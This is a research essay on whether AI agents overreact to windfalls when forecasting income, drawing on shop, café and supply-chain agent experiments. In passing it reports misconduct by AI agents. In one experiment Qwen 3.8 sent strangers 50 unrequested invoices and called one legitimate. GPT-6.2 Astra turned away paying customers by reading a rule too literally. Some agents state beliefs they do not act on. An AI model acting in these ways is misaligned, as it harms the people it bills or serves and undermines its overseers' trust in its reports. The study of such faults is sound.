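There is some reason to expect those models to forecast better. Bini and colleagues also asked ten questions about beliefs, on topics such as ignoring base rates. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten. Zhang and colleagues left out models built to reason at length before they answer, and switched off optional reasoning modes. A 2026 agent can usually reason first, or write a short program that estimates persistence from its sales records, but it might not do either after a good week.

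The jumps were also much smaller than the shop's windfall, as they were in the demand experiments on people. In the series that Afrouzi and colleagues designed, only about one shock in 370 is larger than three standard deviations. A model might leave a figure as extreme as the windfall out of its forecast, or it might apply its usual rule and make a far larger error than any in these tests.

### Possible causes

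The best-supported explanation researchers have offered for why models overreact is that recent data are the easiest to recall, but the evidence for it comes from people. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people judge the long-run average of a series partly from the latest value, because recalling older values takes effort. The second shop owner above made this mistake, and it explains why people's errors were larger at longer horizons. Diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the latest change in a sound forecast, explain the results less well. People still overreacted when ρ was 0, even though the sound forecast never changes in that case and so leaves nothing to exaggerate.

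Afrouzi and colleagues tested their theory by drawing people's attention away from the latest value. In one version, they added a red line at zero to the graph. In another, participants had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. Both changes reduced overreaction. A language model has all 40 values in its context window, so it doesn't need to recall them as a person does, though it may still give too much weight to the end of the list. None of the language-model studies above included these tests.

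Another possible cause of the forecasting error is anchoring, which means starting from a given number and adjusting too little. Yee and Koh found that models are prone to anchoring in a separate task. The correlation between an arbitrary starting figure and the final estimate was 0.61 for models and 0.43 for people, but that doesn't show that anchoring causes the error here. Gao and colleagues may also have encouraged anchoring by asking Qwen3-32B for changes from the latest value. They chose that wording because people seem to anchor on that value. Asking the same model for the next value instead would show how much the wording matters.

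Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that models pick up the error from financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums, where writers often assume that recent performance will continue. This is a conjecture, and it explains the results for stock returns better than those for bare series of numbers. Yee and Koh make nearly the opposite guess, that models learned to avoid biases because so many texts describe them as mistakes. To decide between the two, researchers would have to vary the training text and see whether the forecasts change. Fine-tuning can reduce the error, but that doesn't show where the error came from.

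The remaining possible explanation for why models extrapolate is human feedback. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and Gao and colleagues suggest that raters who extrapolate may have rewarded forecasts that do the same. Bini and colleagues suspect that feedback makes models' preferences more human, for example in their attitude to risk. But they found that larger and more advanced models had more rational beliefs, which they tentatively attribute to more data and computing power. A direct test would give the same series to a model before and after training on feedback. Zhang and colleagues attribute models' more humanlike behavior to such training, but all 11 of their models had gone through it, so they could not compare them with models that had not.

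## What agents do with money and stock

Agents that run businesses leave records of their sales, orders and bank balances, but rarely of what they expected to earn. That makes their mistakes hard to interpret. An agent might buy too much stock because it wrongly expects a burst of demand to last, because it has the wrong aim, such as pleasing a customer, or because it has lost the record of its previous order. It may also have made an unusual choice that it wouldn't repeat in a rerun of the same week.

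### A run on metal cubes

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An employee light-heartedly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed with a burst of orders for what the agent later called "specialty metal items". The shop's steepest loss came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

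The demand for tungsten cubes lasted, even though it started as a joke. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, describes another agent that later made a profit on some types of cube. A forecast that people would keep buying cubes might therefore have been correct, although some of the early buyers probably wanted them only because they were so cheap.

A better sales forecast would not have prevented the loss. A shop that pays $50 per cube and sells them for $40 each loses $100 on ten cubes and $1,000 on a hundred, even if it sells them all.

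In other cases the agent reacted too little to demand. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind, and so passed up a one-off profit of about $85. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, it had the wrong aim. Memory was also a problem. After an employee questioned its discounts, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten the decision or given in to the next customer who asked.

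### A good day and a quarterly target

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added tools and procedures that helped it make money. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager agent called Seymour Cash. In one message, the manager praised the shopkeeper for taking $408.75 in a day, or 208% of the target. The same message put revenue for the quarter at $2,649.20, or 17.7% of a $15,000 target.

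The shop still had $12,350.80 to earn. That would take about 30 more days as good as the one the manager praised, or 63 days at the daily target of roughly $197. The manager gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The manager may have combined figures from different times or subtracted incorrectly.

None of this shows that the manager expected to bring in $408.75 every day. A target can differ from a forecast, and the message reported the shortfall right after the praise.

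Another message is better evidence of a conversation that had lost its purpose than of a revenue forecast, although it looks much more like overextrapolation. After nearly 13 hours, the manager announced that the business had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The two agents had been chatting through the night, and the same exchange was full of phrases like "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares the exchange to the "spiritual bliss" behaviour it had described in its documentation for Claude 4. It doesn't mention any purchase or contract that the agents based on the infinite pipeline.

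The manager's financial decisions suggest it had the wrong aim. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up revenue as discounts do. Anthropic suspects that helpfulness training led the models to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

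The manager was also willing to commit to future prices. An employee asked the shop to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. The manager proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the price range it had found, for a total of $260. The shop would pay the employee the difference if the price rose and receive the difference if it fell.

Today's price may be a reasonable forecast for January, as with the IBM share prices. The manager's clearer mistake was taking on the risk without charging for it. If onions had doubled in price, the shop would have owed the employee $260. The manager cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

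### The café's opening weeks

The Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in mid-April 2026 had something closer to a windfall. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the business while human baristas make the coffee. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first 14 days. Mona also negotiated two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

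If the $4,659 includes both payments, a simple run-rate forecast would be $333 a day. Without the two deals, the café took in only $242 a day, so counting them as ordinary sales would make the forecast 37% too high.

Both deals required something in return, though. The café owed 300 coffees for the $952, or $3.17 each, and some of the people who used the vouchers might otherwise have paid. The pastry money is best treated as about $24 a week for 13 weeks. An agent needs to record both who paid it and what it promised in return.

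The opening crowd was probably temporary too. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. At $10 each, ten sales would bring in $100, less than a third of the average daily revenue in the opening weeks. A budget based on those weeks would have greatly overestimated later revenue.

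No published forecast shows whether Mona made that mistake, but it was spending quickly. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget. Some of the spending went on setting up the business. Mona also began recruiting within days of receiving the lease, so a busy opening can't explain why it decided to hire.

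Even a perfect forecast of customer numbers would not have prevented Mona's strangest purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs that Mona ordered for a kitchen without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

Lost information better explains some of the other cases. PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. The repeated orders fit Andon Labs' suspicion that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they left its context window.

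The 6,000 napkins that Landymore mentions are harder to judge. If each customer uses two, they would last ten months with ten customers a day but only a month with 100. Whether the order was excessive depends on how many customers Mona could reasonably expect. Mona also ordered too much bread on some days and missed the ordering deadline on others. It could have ordered too much because it overreacted to a busy day, but checking this would require the café's daily sales and orders.

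At least one agent has recognised that an opening crowd may not last. Thirteen days after Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco opened, with revenue growing, its AI manager wrote in the post *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once" and that quality had to bring them back. This distinction is right, but the agent may not have applied it when ordering stock.

### Fifteen companies and twelve sales

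Andon Labs' contest in December 2026 gave newer models several attempts each. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies on 30 November and ran them for 77 hours. Andon Labs lists each company's sales and losses, and Faisal gives each model's revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average costs per company | Average loss per company | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
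| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

The costs in the table are each company's loss plus its revenue, and they exclude computing. All 15 companies lost money, and Astra, the model that spent the least, came first. Andon Labs said Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs added that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

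Astra's forecast was still right. A company that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15. But the contest lasted only 77 hours, so advertising had very little time to pay for itself, and the same pessimism could be costly over a year. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivering within 24 hours very literally, a problem unrelated to forecasting demand.

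Claude's worst result came from a company that printed funeral programmes on the day they were ordered. It made two sales totalling $338 and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841 of its $1,000. At $169 a sale, it would have needed five sales to cover its costs.

If the agent increased its advertising after the first sale, it may have inferred too much from a single customer. If it spent most of the money before anyone had bought anything, the spending was a gamble on a new product. A dated list of sales and advertising payments could show which happened, but the totals can't.

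The agent could have learned very little about demand from a first sale. If a company makes one sale in a day, the 95% confidence interval for its average sales rate runs from one sale every 40 days to more than five a day. Claude's five companies made 4, 0, 1, 2 and 4 sales. If all five had faced the same underlying demand, chance alone would produce sales at least this uneven about one time in five.

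### Making money before a deadline

Agents with a short deadline may spend quickly for reasons unrelated to expected income. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. An agent that forecasts from its account history could easily count a payment like that as income, though it should not.

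Another agent, Qwen 3.8, set up a service that checks software code, then sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't asked for. In its written reasoning, the agent described one of these invoices as "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. Recording the invoices as revenue would have badly overstated the agent's income, but the main fault was the agent's aim, since it sought payment regardless of whether anyone owed it money.

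An earlier run gave the model GPT 5.6 Sol $350, 24 hours and an existing iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* quotes the prompt as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent arranged a $99.50 campaign with 50 paid testers and encouraged them to pay for the app. It was paying for this demand itself and had no reason to expect it to continue after the campaign ended.

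In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times and finally made it free. It ended with 66 users, no new revenue and a balance of $250.50. The headline loss of $447 is much larger than the $99.50 drop in the balance, so the loss presumably includes the cost of computing. The price changes fit a prompt that rewards growth before a deadline. Giving away subscriptions makes little sense for an agent that expects strong future sales, but it may increase the number of users by the end of the day.

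Bottleneck Labs reportedly also told its agents that unspent money would count for nothing, but neither prompt, as quoted in its main text, contains that instruction, so it remains unconfirmed. Such an instruction would make quick spending sensible, as it is with computing credits that expire, but the agents didn't behave as if they were following it. The seven models kept about 83% of their combined $2,100, and GPT 5.6 Sol kept about 72% of its $350.

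### Five dollars for eleven agents

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology sent 11 agents the details of a prepaid card with $5 on it as a gift. They wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but used real money. The message thanked each agent for its help, told it to do whatever it wanted with the money, and asked it to spend it.

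Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three donated the money to charity. One donation went to the Wikimedia Foundation after a researcher completed the payment for the agent. The other two went to Médecins Sans Frontières and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

The refusals had little to do with thrift. Claude Opus 4.6 said it had no personal desires and no use for purchases. GPT 5.1 treated the message as a security problem and advised the researchers to freeze the card. Minimax 2.5 concluded that someone was trying to make it commit fraud. Most of these agents were coding assistants or chatbots with no business to run, so they had good reason to be suspicious of a stranger's card details.

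The donations are equally weak evidence of how agents plan, because the researchers had asked the agents to spend the money and none of the agents had a regular income to compare it with. The choice of charity seemed to depend on context. A ChatGPT agent with access to a security researcher's past conversations chose the digital-rights group, while one without that access chose the medical charity. But the researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

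Cesarano and colleagues didn't ask the agents how much money they expected to receive in future. No published test yet appears to have given an agent a windfall and recorded its income forecast. Given the many refusals, such a test should probably pay the money into an account the agent already uses. Otherwise it may measure how agents respond to suspected fraud.

### How one large order spreads

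Researchers can collect more data from simulated supply chains because they can repeat the same conditions many times. Most of these simulations are based on the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor each decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and a factory decides how much to produce. Goods take weeks to arrive. Each company pays to store unsold goods and pays a penalty when it can't fill an order.

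In the usual version, only the retailer sees what customers buy. The wholesaler sees the retailer's orders and has to work out whether an unusually large one reflects a lasting rise in demand. The shop that receives $1,100 in one week has much the same problem.

A wrong answer can produce large swings in orders. Suppose the wholesaler keeps enough goods in stock or on the way to cover four weeks of expected demand. Each week it should order:

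order = units sold this week + 4 × (new forecast − old forecast)

The retailer normally orders 4 units a week but orders 8 once. If the wholesaler adds half of the surprise to its forecast, the forecast rises from 4 to 6, and the wholesaler orders 8 + 4 × 2, or 16 units. When the retailer goes back to 4, the forecast falls to 5 and the wholesaler orders nothing. The retailer's 4 extra units have raised the wholesaler's order by 12 one week and cut it to zero the next, which gives the distributor an even more confusing signal to interpret. Economists call this growth in order swings along the chain the bullwhip effect.

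A correct forecast can also cause a large order. If the retailer's demand has doubled for good, the wholesaler should immediately order 24 units, 8 to replace what it sold and 16 to build up its stock. Large swings in orders are therefore only indirect evidence of overextrapolation.

### Randomness in the agents' own orders

AI agents add swings in orders that customer demand doesn't cause. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent run each of the four companies. The agents played the same 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, with identical customer demand every time. With the small Qwen-3 4B model, the retailer's orders differed little from run to run, but the orders of companies further up the supply chain differed much more, and the differences grew as the game went on.

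Long and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity:

variance of orders = variance caused by demand + average variance when demand is fixed

The first term is the variance of the agent's average orders across the possible paths of customer demand. The second is the variance of its orders when it faces the same path repeatedly. For example, if two paths are equally likely and the agent orders 4 units on average in one and 8 in the other, the first term is 4. If its orders also have a standard deviation of 3 within each path, the second term is 9. The total variance is then 13, and about 70% of it comes from the agent.

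Long and colleagues then held customer demand at exactly 4 units every week. Orders still varied widely between runs, especially at the companies furthest from the customer. The agents had no change in customer demand to overreact to, so the swings must have started with their own decisions. Bad forecasts could still have made the swings larger, because a wholesaler doesn't know that a large order from the retailer was a random choice.

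To reduce differences between runs, Long and colleagues asked the models for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but large differences remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable rule for managing stock and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting goods already on the way.

Randomness still matters. An agent that applied a bad rule in exactly the same way every time would place the same orders in every run. Some randomness must have remained after the vote, and the agents' ordering rules and the delays then amplified it.

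Even with these swings, the agents could do better than people. Average costs were 77% lower for Qwen-3 4B than for teams of students, and 33% lower for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's results varied widely, though, with an average cost of 3,927 and a worst run of 8,644. A single run of a business may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent would usually perform, which makes the results from the office shop and the café harder to interpret.

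### Ordering in batches

Some swings in orders come from buying several weeks' worth of goods at once. If customers buy 12 units every week and a retailer orders 24 every other week, the retailer orders the right amount overall, but its supplier sees weekly orders of 24, 0, 24 and 0. If the supplier treats each 24 as a lasting rise in demand, it will make the same mistake as a shop that expects another bulk order every week.

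*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found this pattern in a supply-chain game with three small reasoning models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Customers bought about 12 units per period for 12 periods. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of orders from the supplier at the far end of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand.

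A sensible stock rule can also amplify demand. A standard rule that Amar tested produced ratios of about 6 to 7 at the retailer and 41 to 120 at the supplier. A rule that simply passed on each order kept the retailer's ratio at 1. DeepSeek amplified demand more than the standard rule at every company, but GPT-6 Luna amplified it less than that rule at the supplier.

DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, compared with 17% for the standard rule. A typical series of orders from GPT-6 Luna as the retailer was 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. The game charged no fixed fee per order, so placing fewer, larger orders saved no money.

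These orders total 126 units. With the retailer's starting stock of 24, that makes 150, close to the expected demand of 144. The agent seems to have estimated average demand reasonably well but timed its orders badly. Someone who saw only one of the 24-unit orders might have concluded that it was overestimating demand.

Amar also repeated the games with GPT-6 Luna, using the same customer demand and instructions. In one game, which included a fire at the supplier's plant both times, the supplier's ratio rose from 8 in the first run to 134 in the second. The fire seemed to make swings at the factory about six times larger in the second set of runs, but it seemed to make almost no difference in the first. With only three demand series for each condition, chance could easily hide a disruption's effect or produce a false one.

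Technical failures can also distort the results. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls to the model failed, and the game counted each failure as an order of zero. This made the agent's orders look more erratic than its decisions were. Amar later recorded the failures separately. A windfall experiment would need to do the same, so that a failed call isn't counted as a forecast of zero income.

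### A warning about a temporary shortage

Newer models can order much more smoothly. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol in a version of the Beer Game with an overseas factory and an import port. In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every company. But the agents had information about how demand varied, which an agent running a new shop would lack, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

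Joo and colleagues then warned the agents that a typhoon might close the port for three days, starting on day 17. On day 11, they put the probability at 50%. On day 15, they either raised it to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

The importer normally receives 4 units a day, so a three-day closure would hold up 12. A simple response to a 50% risk is for the importer to add half of that, or 6 units, to its target stock. The table compares this benchmark with the four models. It shows the whole chain's extra orders when the update raised the risk, and the change in cost averaged over all possible outcomes.

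| Decision-maker | Extra units ordered | Change in cost because of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

Three of the four models ordered far more than the benchmark. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although neither bought directly through the port. Costs clearly rose for the two Claude models, which did worse with the warning in all ten demand series, but the rise for Terra and Sol could be due to chance.

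The agents could tell how long the danger would last. One Sonnet retailer justified its larger order by mentioning "a possible port suspension around day 17-20". So an agent can recognise that an event is temporary and still overreact to it.

Part of the problem was that the agents could respond to the same warning more than once. Joo and colleagues suggest that the agents placed another extra order each day a warning was in effect. An agent should order less once enough extra goods are on the way, but the Sonnet agents gave goods on order at most 27% of the weight they gave goods in stock, even though their instructions listed both every day.

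Even after an update showed the storm turning away, the Sonnet agents together ordered 5.4 units more than normal that day, while the benchmark ordered 1.9 fewer than normal. If the port did close, the agents ordered still more during the closure, even though nothing could arrive until it reopened.

An agent could make a similar mistake without expecting another windfall. It might correctly decide that a $1,000 gift covers one $1,000 purchase, then order again the next day because the first payment hasn't gone through and the money is still in its account.

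Joo and colleagues tested the models with only one wording of the instructions and at low reasoning effort, so the same models might do better with more time to reason. Even under these conditions, Terra's extra orders were close to the benchmark, so overreaction isn't inevitable.

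## Miscalibration, mistaken goals or missing context

Suppose the shop's agent signs the 50-week storage lease at $300 a week just after the $1,100 week, and the extra $1,000 was a gift. Miscalibration, a mistaken goal or missing context could each cause that decision, but a better forecast would prevent it in only some cases.

### Three explanations and chance

A miscalibrated agent makes forecasts that are systematically wrong given the information it has. It can read the payer's note, "a one-time thank-you", see that income was about $100 a week for 29 earlier weeks, and still expect $1,100 a week. If that forecast were right, the agent could afford the lease.

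An agent with a mistaken goal forecasts its income well but spends for the wrong purpose. It expects to earn $100 a week and still signs the lease, because it is trying to grow, reach a sales target or win a customer's approval.

An agent that lacks context forecasts sensibly from an incomplete record, such as a summary that gives only the latest week's income and leaves out the payer's note.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) describes a similar puzzle in medicine. An agent may fail to ask a patient follow-up questions because it is too sure of its diagnosis, or to avoid burdening the patient. A developer needs to know which reason applies before trying to fix the problem.

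Chance could also produce the lease, since an agent may decide differently from run to run, as the agents in the simulated supply chains did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For a numerical forecast, the error is the average squared difference between the agent's answers and the right one. Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose 30 copies of the shop's agent read the payer's note, and 15 forecast $100 a week while the other 15 forecast $500. The average is $300, so the bias is $200. The standard deviation is also $200, so the squared bias and the variance each contribute half of the error. An owner who ran the agent once would see a forecast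 that was either exactly right or off by $400.

In tests on science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. An agent that runs a shop for months takes many actions, so chance may account for much of its error.

### Forecasts of success

The most detailed evidence on whether agents are miscalibrated about their own prospects concerns task success rather than income. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT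 models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers let it see all its earlier contracts, decisions and results, and instructed it to maximise profit and learn from its failures.

The models could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every one. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

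At the ninth contract, every model still predicted it would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 had hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and it made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

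The models that improved did so mainly by taking fewer risks, and they became only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could solve. An owner therefore can't infer from higher profits alone that experience has corrected an agent's forecasts.

### Decisions based on those forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. They grouped the offers by the model's profit so far. In each group they looked for a threshold, such as an estimated 75% chance of success, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions.

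At the threshold, a rational model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *p* is the threshold and *u*(*w*) is the value the model places on a total profit of *w* dollars, then

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

A threshold of 75% means that a one-dollar loss counts three times as much as a one-dollar gain. A model that only maximized its average profit would have a threshold of 50%. All the models were risk-averse, which explains how a small drop in confidence could lead to many more refusals.

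Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided more or less rationally but did poorly because they were overconfident. That fits miscalibration, since the models had a clear goal and a full record of their results. But any threshold between 0% and 100% implies that a model prefers more profit to less, so the equation could not have detected a model that didn't. Also, if a model accepts 95% of offers at every level of profit, some threshold will predict at least 95% of its decisions, even if the model ignores its own estimates. The result is more informative for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which came to decline about half of the offers.

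### Forecasts during and after the work

More information doesn't necessarily correct an agent's forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at several points during it, and after seeing the finished code.

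| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Halfway | Three-quarters through | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work, but about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. By the three-quarter point, Claude Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic. When its copies saw a finished piece of code, which often looked plausible, their estimates rose again to more than twice the actual success rate. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, small differences between the models could be due to chance, but the gaps between predicted and actual success are far too large to be explained by chance.

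Missing context is therefore a poor explanation for this overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern on longer tasks, where the models gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

Some later models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points on two sets of computer tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the confidence of GPT-5.1 agents exceeded their success rate on all five benchmarks. But GPT-6.2 Astra may be an exception, since it won Andon Labs' company contest partly through pessimism.

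### From success to income

An agent paid by the job will overestimate its income if it overestimates how often it succeeds. Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex attempted all 100 of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Its predicted success rate of 73% implies a profit of $46, but at its actual rate of 35% it would lose $30.

An agent can make this error without a windfall. If it always expects 50% too much, it would forecast $150 a week for the shop both before and after the gift. Researchers therefore also need a forecast made without the windfall to measure overextrapolation.

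In one respect, the contract results even suggest the opposite of overextrapolation. The models kept expecting to succeed after repeated failures, so they reacted too little to recent results. A model that overextrapolated would have cut its estimate sharply after a failure and raised it sharply after a success. Barkan and colleagues report averages over all the sequences, which can't show whether some models also overextrapolated.

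The link between forecasts and decisions is more likely to carry over to a shop's agent. If an agent accepts contracts because it expects to succeed, it may also sign a lease because it expects the income to cover the rent. Experience would probably correct a shop's agent more slowly, though, because it may take weeks to see whether demand has risen, while the models got immediate feedback on whether their code was correct.

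*AI Financial Advice* (2026) comes closer to income planning. In its simulations, losing a job cut a household's income by about half, and a language model advised the household to cut its spending by a similar percentage. In the benchmark life-cycle model, spending barely fell because the household drew on its savings. The language model may have treated the loss of income as lasting, or it may have matched spending to current income without forecasting.

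### A test with the $1,100 week

Researchers could separate the explanations by starting many copies of the shop's agent from the same saved point, just after the $1,100 week, and varying three things:

- Half of the copies see the payer's note, and the other half see only the weekly total.
- Half have instructions to make the shop grow as fast as possible, and the other half to keep it solvent for the remaining 50 weeks.
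- Half forecast the shop's weekly income before they write a spending plan, and the other half write the plan first.

The researchers also tell every copy that only one in ten past jumps of this kind lasted. The correct forecast is then $100 a week with the note and $200 without it. Each copy states in its plan the largest extra weekly cost it would commit to for all 50 weeks. If the money was a gift, it can cover at most $20 a week.

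| Explanation | Effect of adding the note | Effect of rewarding survival instead of growth | Effect of asking for the forecast first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | The forecast may fall but is too high with the note, without it or both | The forecast stays too high, and spending still depends on it | Little change |
| Mistaken goal | The forecast falls from $200 to $100, but spending stays high | Spending falls and the forecast stays the same | Little change |
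| Missing context | The forecast falls from $200 to $100, and spending falls with it | The forecast stays the same, and spending may become more cautious | Little change |

An agent that only lacks context makes no forecasting mistake in any version of the test, since $200 is the right forecast for a record without the note. But an improvement after adding the note doesn't prove that missing context was the only problem. An agent that forecasts $600 without the note and $100 with it is also miscalibrated, because $600 is far too high when nine in ten jumps fade.

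An agent may also get a mistaken goal from its training rather than its instructions. Anthropic suspected that training had made its AI shopkeeper too eager to please. Such an agent might overspend even when its instructions reward survival. The sign of this would be a correct forecast alongside a commitment that the forecast can't support.

None of the three explanations predicts that asking the agent for an income forecast before the plan will greatly improve the plan. If it does, and the forecast is the same whether it comes before or after the plan, the agent was able to forecast its income but didn't use the forecast when planning.

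The researchers would also need a control group with an ordinary $100 week, to show whether the agent's forecasts are always too high. And they should save the exact text the model received before each forecast, because the scaffold might drop the note from a copy that was supposed to receive it.

To measure how much the forecasts vary by chance, the researchers could run 30 copies of each of the eight versions, 240 in all, plus the control group. If the forecasts within each version have a standard deviation of $200, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about $100 between the averages of two versions. Comparing all 120 copies that saw the note with the 120 that didn't would cut that margin to about $50. The researchers should also look at the individual forecasts, since the average could be $300 even if some copies got the answer exactly right.

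### Agents with more than one fault

An agent can have several of these faults at once. Suppose the money was a gift, the note is missing, and the agent forecasts $600 a week. Its forecast is $500 too high. The missing note accounts for $100 of that, because the best forecast possible without it was $200, and miscalibration accounts for the other $400. If the agent then commits to spending $900 a week, its forecast can't explain the last $300, which may come from its goal.

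Goals can affect forecasts too. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play an investment game in which every gamble lost money on average. When the prompt asked a model to set its own profit target, it went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. Telling models to maximise their final balance made no difference. The self-set targets weren't reliable stopping points either, since the model raised its target during play in nearly half of the games where it had set one.

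The odds were the same with and without a target, so a mistaken goal seems to be the cause. But Lee and colleagues also found more language typical of gamblers' false beliefs in the conditions where models took the most risk. The targets may therefore have made the models more optimistic as well as more reckless. In the shop test, a higher forecast under the growth goal than under the survival goal would suggest such optimism.

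### Whether the stated forecast drives the plan

The test works only if agents act on the forecasts they state. An agent might write "$100 a week" when asked, then plan as if it expected far more.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found cases of this kind in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through a simple grid of walls and corridors. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall but correctly reported that the wall blocked its path. Its preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, and the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases.

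The model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, usually well before it wrote the decision down. If an agent plans the same way, a forecast late in its reasoning may come after it has chosen the plan.

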